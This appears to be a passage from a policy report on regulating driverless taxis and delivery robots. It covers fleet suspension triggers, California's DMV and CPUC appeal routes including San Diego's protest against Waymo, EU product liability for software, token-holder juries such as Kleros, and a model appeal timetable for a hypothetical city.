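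The operator or any of three duty officials can suspend the whole fleet. They must do so if a taxi drives through a fire cordon, if two taxis make the same dangerous mistake within a day, or if the operator can't explain an injury within six hours. They may also suspend it on other evidence if they write down why. In an orderly suspension, the taxis take no new passengers, finish short trips and park at places the fire department has approved.

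A separate command halts every taxi where it stands, for cases such as a hacker taking control, and two of the three officials must approve it. If each official independently has a 70% chance of answering within ten minutes, at least two will answer in that time in 78% of cases, while at least one will answer in 97%. The city accepts the greater risk of delay because only this command could block every main road. Each taxi can still stop itself immediately if its own systems fail.

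A suspension by one official ends after 24 hours unless the permit official confirms it. The permit official can continue it for as long as the probability of a fault stays above the council's threshold, but must publish within three days the evidence and the conditions for restarting. At the next council meeting, the official explains any false alarms, and the council can then change the list of triggers.

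The city cannot order a product recall. If the independent tester finds a fault in the software, the city sends the evidence to the operator and to NHTSA on the same day. It restricts its own taxis as far as state law allows, without waiting for NHTSA.

After a confirmed fault, the operator repairs the software and the tester repeats the situation that caused the problem, with variations that the operator hasn't seen. Ten taxis then return for a week and drive about 11,500 miles in total. If the repair has failed and the fault still causes 20 extra injuries per million miles, the expected number of extra injuries that week is 0.23, compared with 2.3 for the full fleet. A week without injuries would therefore be weak evidence that the repair had worked. But if the fault also makes a taxi brake late once every 2,000 miles on average, ten taxis that still had the fault would brake late about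 six times in the week, and the chance of seeing no late braking would be less than 1%. The tester therefore counts late braking, and the other 90 taxis stay parked until the count is finished.

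## Disputes and appeals

The operator may think the official was wrong to keep its taxis parked, while a cyclists' group may think the official should never have approved them. Someone injured by a taxi has to find a way to pay for treatment. The table compares the procedures for these disputes, using California for the first two and the European Union for compensation.

| | Operator contests a refusal or suspension | City or resident contests an approval | Injured person seeks compensation |
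|---|---|---|---|
| Who may bring it | The manufacturer that wants or holds the permit | Anyone may protest, but only protesters may ask for a review | Anyone the product has injured |
| Time limit | 60 days after a refusal, 5 after an immediate suspension | 20 days to protest, 10 to ask for a review, 30 to ask for a rehearing | Usually three years |
| Who decides | The head of the DMV, or an employee the head appoints | Staff of the Public Utilities Commission, then the commissioners, then a court | A national court |
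| Evidence available | The DMV's evidence against the company | The company's published filing | Relevant evidence that the defendant holds |
| Do the robots keep running? | Not after an immediate suspension | Yes, and new service can start once staff approve it | Yes |

### An operator's hearing

Under the California DMV's regulations, a company given the normal 30 days' notice of a suspension has ten days to request a hearing before the suspension starts. If the DMV hasn't decided by the start date, it must postpone the suspension, so the cars stay on the road. If the DMV orders an immediate suspension, the company has five days to request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request. The order remains in force in the meantime.

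The example city's stopping rule supports keeping the cars parked until the hearing. The losses from a stop and the harm it avoids both grow with the miles not driven, so if the chance of a fault is high enough to justify a one-day stop, it also justifies a stop of 26 days, the longest wait for a hearing.

The hearing's main weakness is that the DMV judges its own order. The hearing officer is the DMV's director or one of its officers or employees, and decides only whether one of the listed grounds for the order applies. A company that loses can go to court, but by then its cars may have been idle for months.

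A company can also send the DMV data on how it has fixed the problem, and the DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied. After the freeway ban of 11 November 2026, Waymo said it was working with the DMV to resume service, the Los Angeles Times reported. Sending data is probably the better route for a company that accepts its cars made a mistake. However, the DMV has no deadline for deciding whether it is satisfied, so a company that disputes the facts still needs the hearing.

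### San Diego's protest against Waymo

On 21 November 2025, the DMV allowed Waymo's driverless cars into new parts of California, including San Diego. Before the company could charge fares there, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) also had to approve Waymo's updated passenger safety plan. Waymo applied on 28 January 2026 with an "advice letter". CPUC's *General Order 96-B* describes this as a quick procedure for requests that should neither be controversial nor raise important policy questions. The procedure does not include an evidentiary hearing.

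The San Diego Metropolitan Transit System (MTS) runs buses and trolleys and also regulates taxis. Its board had voted almost unanimously on 15 January to oppose Waymo's expansion without local regulation, according to KPBS's *MTS board opposes expansion of Waymo in San Diego* (2026). In its formal protest, MTS made three arguments:

- Waymo's cars could block streets or trolley tracks, as they might in a power outage like San Francisco's in December 2025.
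- The service would harm the taxi industry.
- Cities and counties should have a say in whether driverless services come to their communities.

The MTS taxi committee filed its own protest about jobs and unequal regulation. The CPUC also received 29 supportive responses, some from cyclists' groups and organisations of blind people. Waymo (2026) replied that neither protest disputed the adequacy of its safety plan. It added that the CPUC had already refused to give municipalities "veto power" over driverless services, partly to avoid a patchwork of local rules.

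CPUC staff approved the plan on 14 August, with immediate effect. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) lists six permitted grounds for a protest, such as faulty notice, a breach of the law, or material errors or omissions in the company's filing. A protest can't rely on policy objections to a request that follows existing rules. Staff therefore rejected both protests. They wrote that taxi competition and local control belonged in the CPUC's separate rulemaking on autonomous vehicles, and that the DMV was responsible for deciding whether the cars could operate safely on public roads.

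Each part of this answer is reasonable, but together they left MTS with nowhere to bring its complaint about trolley tracks. The DMV had approved the expansion two months before the protest period opened, and its regulations offer hearings to manufacturers but not to transit agencies. MTS weakened its case by combining a safety problem with the interests of the taxi industry it regulates. Even so, some public body should have had to respond to the safety problem on its merits.

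The protest may have had an indirect effect. In May, staff asked Waymo for more information on how it would protect riders during operational disruptions, which was close to MTS's first concern. The CPUC does not say that the protest prompted this request, and the San Francisco outage alone may have prompted it. After Waymo replied, the public had ten days to object, and nobody did.

MTS might have done better to challenge the plan itself. The CPUC requires the plan to cover unsafe situations outside the car, so MTS could have argued that the plan left out what happens to a passenger whose car stops on a trolley track. But such arguments can fail too. In 2024, a taxi workers' group complained that Waymo's plan included too little about emergency crews. According to the CPUC's *Draft Resolution TL-19150* (2024), nothing required the plan to cover them.

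### Rehearing and court review

A protester who loses before the staff still has three steps available.

1. Within ten days, it can ask the commissioners to review the decision. It must show that the staff acted unlawfully or made an error. For the San Diego approval, the deadline was 24 August.
2. Once the commissioners have ruled, it has 30 days to apply for a rehearing. It can't skip this step, because only a rehearing application preserves its right to appeal, under the CPUC's rules of procedure.
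3. If the commissioners refuse, it has another 30 days to ask a state appeal court or the California Supreme Court to review the decision. The court generally accepts no new evidence.

The last rule makes the lack of an evidentiary hearing more serious, because a city that couldn't question Waymo's engineers at the start won't be able to question them in court either.

The cars usually keep running during a dispute. In *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch*, Aere (2026) reported on 21 August that Waymo was ready to start, three days before the deadline for the first step of an appeal. Under *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 20 § 16.1*, a rehearing application can suspend an order if it is filed at least ten days before the order takes effect. An approval that takes effect on the day it is issued leaves no time to file one.

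Earlier challenges to Waymo show that these steps usually achieve little. In March 2024, San Mateo County, the Los Angeles transport department, a San Francisco transport agency and the taxi workers' group asked the commissioners to review an expansion. They wanted evidentiary hearings, and some also wanted an environmental review. The commissioners upheld the approval 101 days later. At that speed, if MTS had filed a request on the last possible day, it would have received an answer in early December.

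San Francisco applied for a rehearing of Waymo's first approval in 2023. The city objected that the approval set no limits on area, hours or fleet size and didn't require data on cars that interfered with traffic. The CPUC modified its resolution that November but kept the approval, and the dispute went to court.

San Diego's council asked for more safeguards in September 2026. *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reports that by November, after the freeway ban and an incident at a San Diego trolley station, local transport officials were again calling for more local control. The officials are right to look beyond appeals. An appeal can correct a decision that breaks the rules, but San Diego objects that the rules give it no power, and only the state can change them.

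### Compensation under the new EU directive

The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products, even if the manufacturer was not careless. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A directive from 1985 continues to govern older ones. The new directive expressly treats software as a product. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that its own update introduces, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

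The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them. This would be nearly impossible if the company kept all the evidence, so a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the injured person shows that the claim is plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.

The court must also presume that the product was defective in any of these cases:

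- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury.
- An obvious malfunction caused the injury during foreseeable use.

When the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect is likely. The same standard applies to showing that the defect caused the injury. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

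Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass national laws that put the directive into effect. Germany's cabinet, for example, approved a bill in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, though courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible. A claimant should therefore check whether the national law is in force. Countries may also differ on whether a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, so a claimant should check that too.

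### A pedestrian and the robot's logs

Suppose a delivery robot knocks a woman down on a pavement in Cologne in June 2027 and breaks her hip. The robot went on the market that March, and Germany's new law is in force. The woman has her hospital records and a witness who says the robot never slowed down. This evidence should make her claim plausible, so she asks the court for the robot's sensor recordings, its software version and the records of similar collisions.

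A company that both built and operates the robot has a strong reason to comply, since the court will otherwise presume a defect. The logs might also help the company by showing that the robot had already stopped and that the woman tripped over it.

The case is harder if a separate delivery company operates the robot and holds the logs. The directive mainly makes manufacturers and importers liable, and the duty to disclose covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so the manufacturer may truthfully answer that it doesn't have the logs. The woman could sue the delivery company for negligence or, if national law allows, ask the court to order it to produce the logs as a third party. Data protection law also gives her a right to request footage in which she can be identified. The European Commission proposed another directive that would have helped people get evidence from the users of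 some AI systems, but withdrew it in 2025.

A city can close much of this gap by making it a permit condition that the operator keep the logs and give them to injured people. California already requires a driverless car to store its sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision in a form that nobody can alter, and the company must preserve it for three years. The DMV can demand the data, but an injured person generally has to sue to get it.

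California's rule doesn't require a recording of what happens after the collision, although the worst part of the Cruise crash was the dragging that followed the impact. The three-year period for keeping data may also be too short for children. In California an injured child generally has until the age of 20 to sue, so the data from a crash that injures a ten-year-old could be deleted seven years before the deadline.

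### Juries of token holders

Some blockchain projects settle disputes with juries instead of courts. The best known is Kleros, which has operated on the Ethereum blockchain since 2018. People who want to be jurors deposit Kleros's token, PNK, in a "court" for a particular kind of dispute. Kleros draws jurors at random, with chances proportional to their deposits, so someone with a large deposit may fill several seats on the same jury.

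The jurors read the evidence online and vote. Those who vote for the winning side share the fees and part of the losing jurors' deposits. Suppose three jurors each risk 1,000 tokens and the total fee is $60. After a 2–1 verdict, the two in the majority each earn $30 and 500 tokens, and the third loses 1,000 tokens.

Either side can appeal by paying for a larger jury, which usually has twice as many seats plus one, so a jury of three is followed by one of seven, then one of 15. The final verdict determines which jurors from the earlier rounds get paid.

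Appeals to larger juries help only if honest jurors hold most of the deposits. If a dishonest group holds 30% of them and everyone else votes correctly, the group wins a majority on a jury of three 21.6% of the time, on a jury of seven 12.6% of the time, and on a jury of 15 5% of the time. If it holds 60%, its chances rise with each appeal, from 65% to 71% to 79%.

The payment rule also rewards jurors for agreeing with each other, whether or not they are right. A juror might spend three hours on a robot's logs and conclude that its brakes failed. If she thinks the others will watch only a short video that makes the pedestrian look careless, she can expect to earn more by voting against her own conclusion.

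Kleros has decided well over a thousand disputes, but most concern small online matters, such as whether an entry belongs on a list. Little independent evidence shows how often its verdicts are correct, and a high rate of agreement among jurors would not show that they are, because jurors are paid to agree. A related system gives reason for caution. In March 2025, holders of the UMA token settled a betting market by ruling that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although no deal had been signed. One holder reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes.

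More encouragingly, a Mexican court in 2021 enforced an arbitration award that relied on a Kleros jury's verdict in a rent dispute. But the landlord and tenant had agreed to arbitration in their lease, and a human arbitrator issued the award.

A pedestrian hasn't signed such an agreement, so she keeps her right to go to court even if the robot's owners prefer a jury of token holders. She could accept that jury after the crash, but she would have good reasons to refuse. The jurors can't force the operator to hand over its logs, and her medical records might end up on a public network permanently.

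Forfeiting a deposit is also too limited a remedy for an injury, because a smart contract can only move money that somebody has already deposited. If an operator posts a $10,000 bond and a broken hip costs $80,000 in treatment and lost wages, paying the whole bond to the injured person still leaves $70,000 uncovered. Forfeiture works better for a contract between members, such as a promise to keep ten taxis available on weekday mornings, because they can agree beforehand on what a broken promise costs.

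### When judges review technical decisions

Ordinary courts can compel evidence and award the full cost of an injury. But if a city leaves a technical question to experts, a judge who has never studied statistics may end up deciding it on appeal.

In the example city, the review panel calculated that the fleet would injure at most 2.8 people a year, with 95% confidence, which was just under the limit of three. Suppose a residents' group appeals. Its statistician argues that crashes come in clusters, which makes the estimate less certain, and puts the upper bound at 3.3. The approval now depends on which calculation the judge accepts.

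Courts often defer to expert panels. The judge checks whether the panel followed the law, considered the relevant evidence and gave reasons that make sense, but doesn't redo the calculation. This keeps the decision with the people who understand it, but a careless panel's decision may be upheld if its written reasons are persuasive. American courts have deferred less on questions of law since 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled that judges need not accept a federal agency's reading of an unclear statute. They still tend to defer to agencies' technical findings.

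The judge can instead appoint an expert who works for neither side. In this case, an independent statistician could use the crash dates to check whether the injuries really cluster. But a judge who can't follow the analysis may just adopt the expert's opinion, which would let one unelected person overrule a panel of seven. Both sides should be able to question the expert publicly.

Remittal means sending the decision back to the original body with instructions. For example, the judge might find that the panel ignored the clustering argument and order it to respond. This is usually the best remedy when the panel missed something, because the experts do the new calculation and the judge checks only that they have done it. But it takes time, and the judge has to decide whether the taxis may run in the meantime. The judge should also state the question the panel must answer, because a panel told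 only to reconsider may repeat its conclusion at greater length.

### An appeal timetable for the example city

The council sets up an appeal board made up of an engineer, a statistician and a lawyer, who chairs it. None of them works for the city, and they follow the same conflict-of-interest rules as the review panel. Including technical members means that fewer questions reach a judge without first being examined by experts.

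| Dispute | Time to appeal | Board's deadline | The taxis meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator contests a refusal | 30 days | 45 days | Stay parked |
| Operator contests a suspension | Any time while it lasts | 7 days | Stay parked |
| Resident, public body or neighbouring town contests an approval | 30 days from publication | 45 days | The existing fleet runs, but the contested part of the new approval waits |
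| Injured person contests a refusal to release logs | Any time while the operator must keep them | 7 days | Run, unless the emergency rules require a stop |

A new approval takes effect 30 days after publication, so that people can appeal first. An appeal on the last day can extend the wait to at most 75 days. For an expansion from 60 taxis to 100, a 75-day delay would mean the taxis drive about 490,000 fewer miles. If they are twice as safe as the driving they replace, the delay would cause about a quarter of an injury on average. To discourage competitors from appealing just to cause delay, the board can dismiss within ten days any appeal that doesn't identify a disputed fact, broken condition or legal error.

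The board forwards policy objections to the council, which must answer them within 30 days. If only the state can act on an objection, the council must say so in its answer. A transit agency worried about its tracks would at least learn who can deal with the problem.

The operator must keep all sensor data recorded from 30 seconds before any contact with a person until somebody has checked the scene and released the car. It sends a copy to the independent tester within 24 hours and to the injured person within 14 days of a request, with software to read it. It keeps the data for ten years, or until an injured child turns 21 if that is later. Claims for money go to the ordinary courts, unless the injured person accepts a settlement.

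Anyone who loses before the board has 30 days to go to court. The city can't set a deadline for the court, but it can make the court's work easier by publishing the evidence, the calculations and the board's reasons.

Suppose the permit official later opens the busiest cycling routes and some quiet residential streets to the taxis. A cyclists' group appeals the opening of the cycling routes on day 20, arguing that the official relied on total injuries and ignored those to cyclists. On day 30 the taxis start using the residential streets, which nobody has contested. The board agrees on day 35 that the cyclists' argument needs an answer, and gives the review panel 21 days to compare the taxis with human drivers using cyclist injuries alone. The panel reports on day 56 that it still can't rule out a higher risk to cyclists from the taxis. The board cancels the approval for the cycling routes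 by day 65, and the operator can apply again when it has more evidence.
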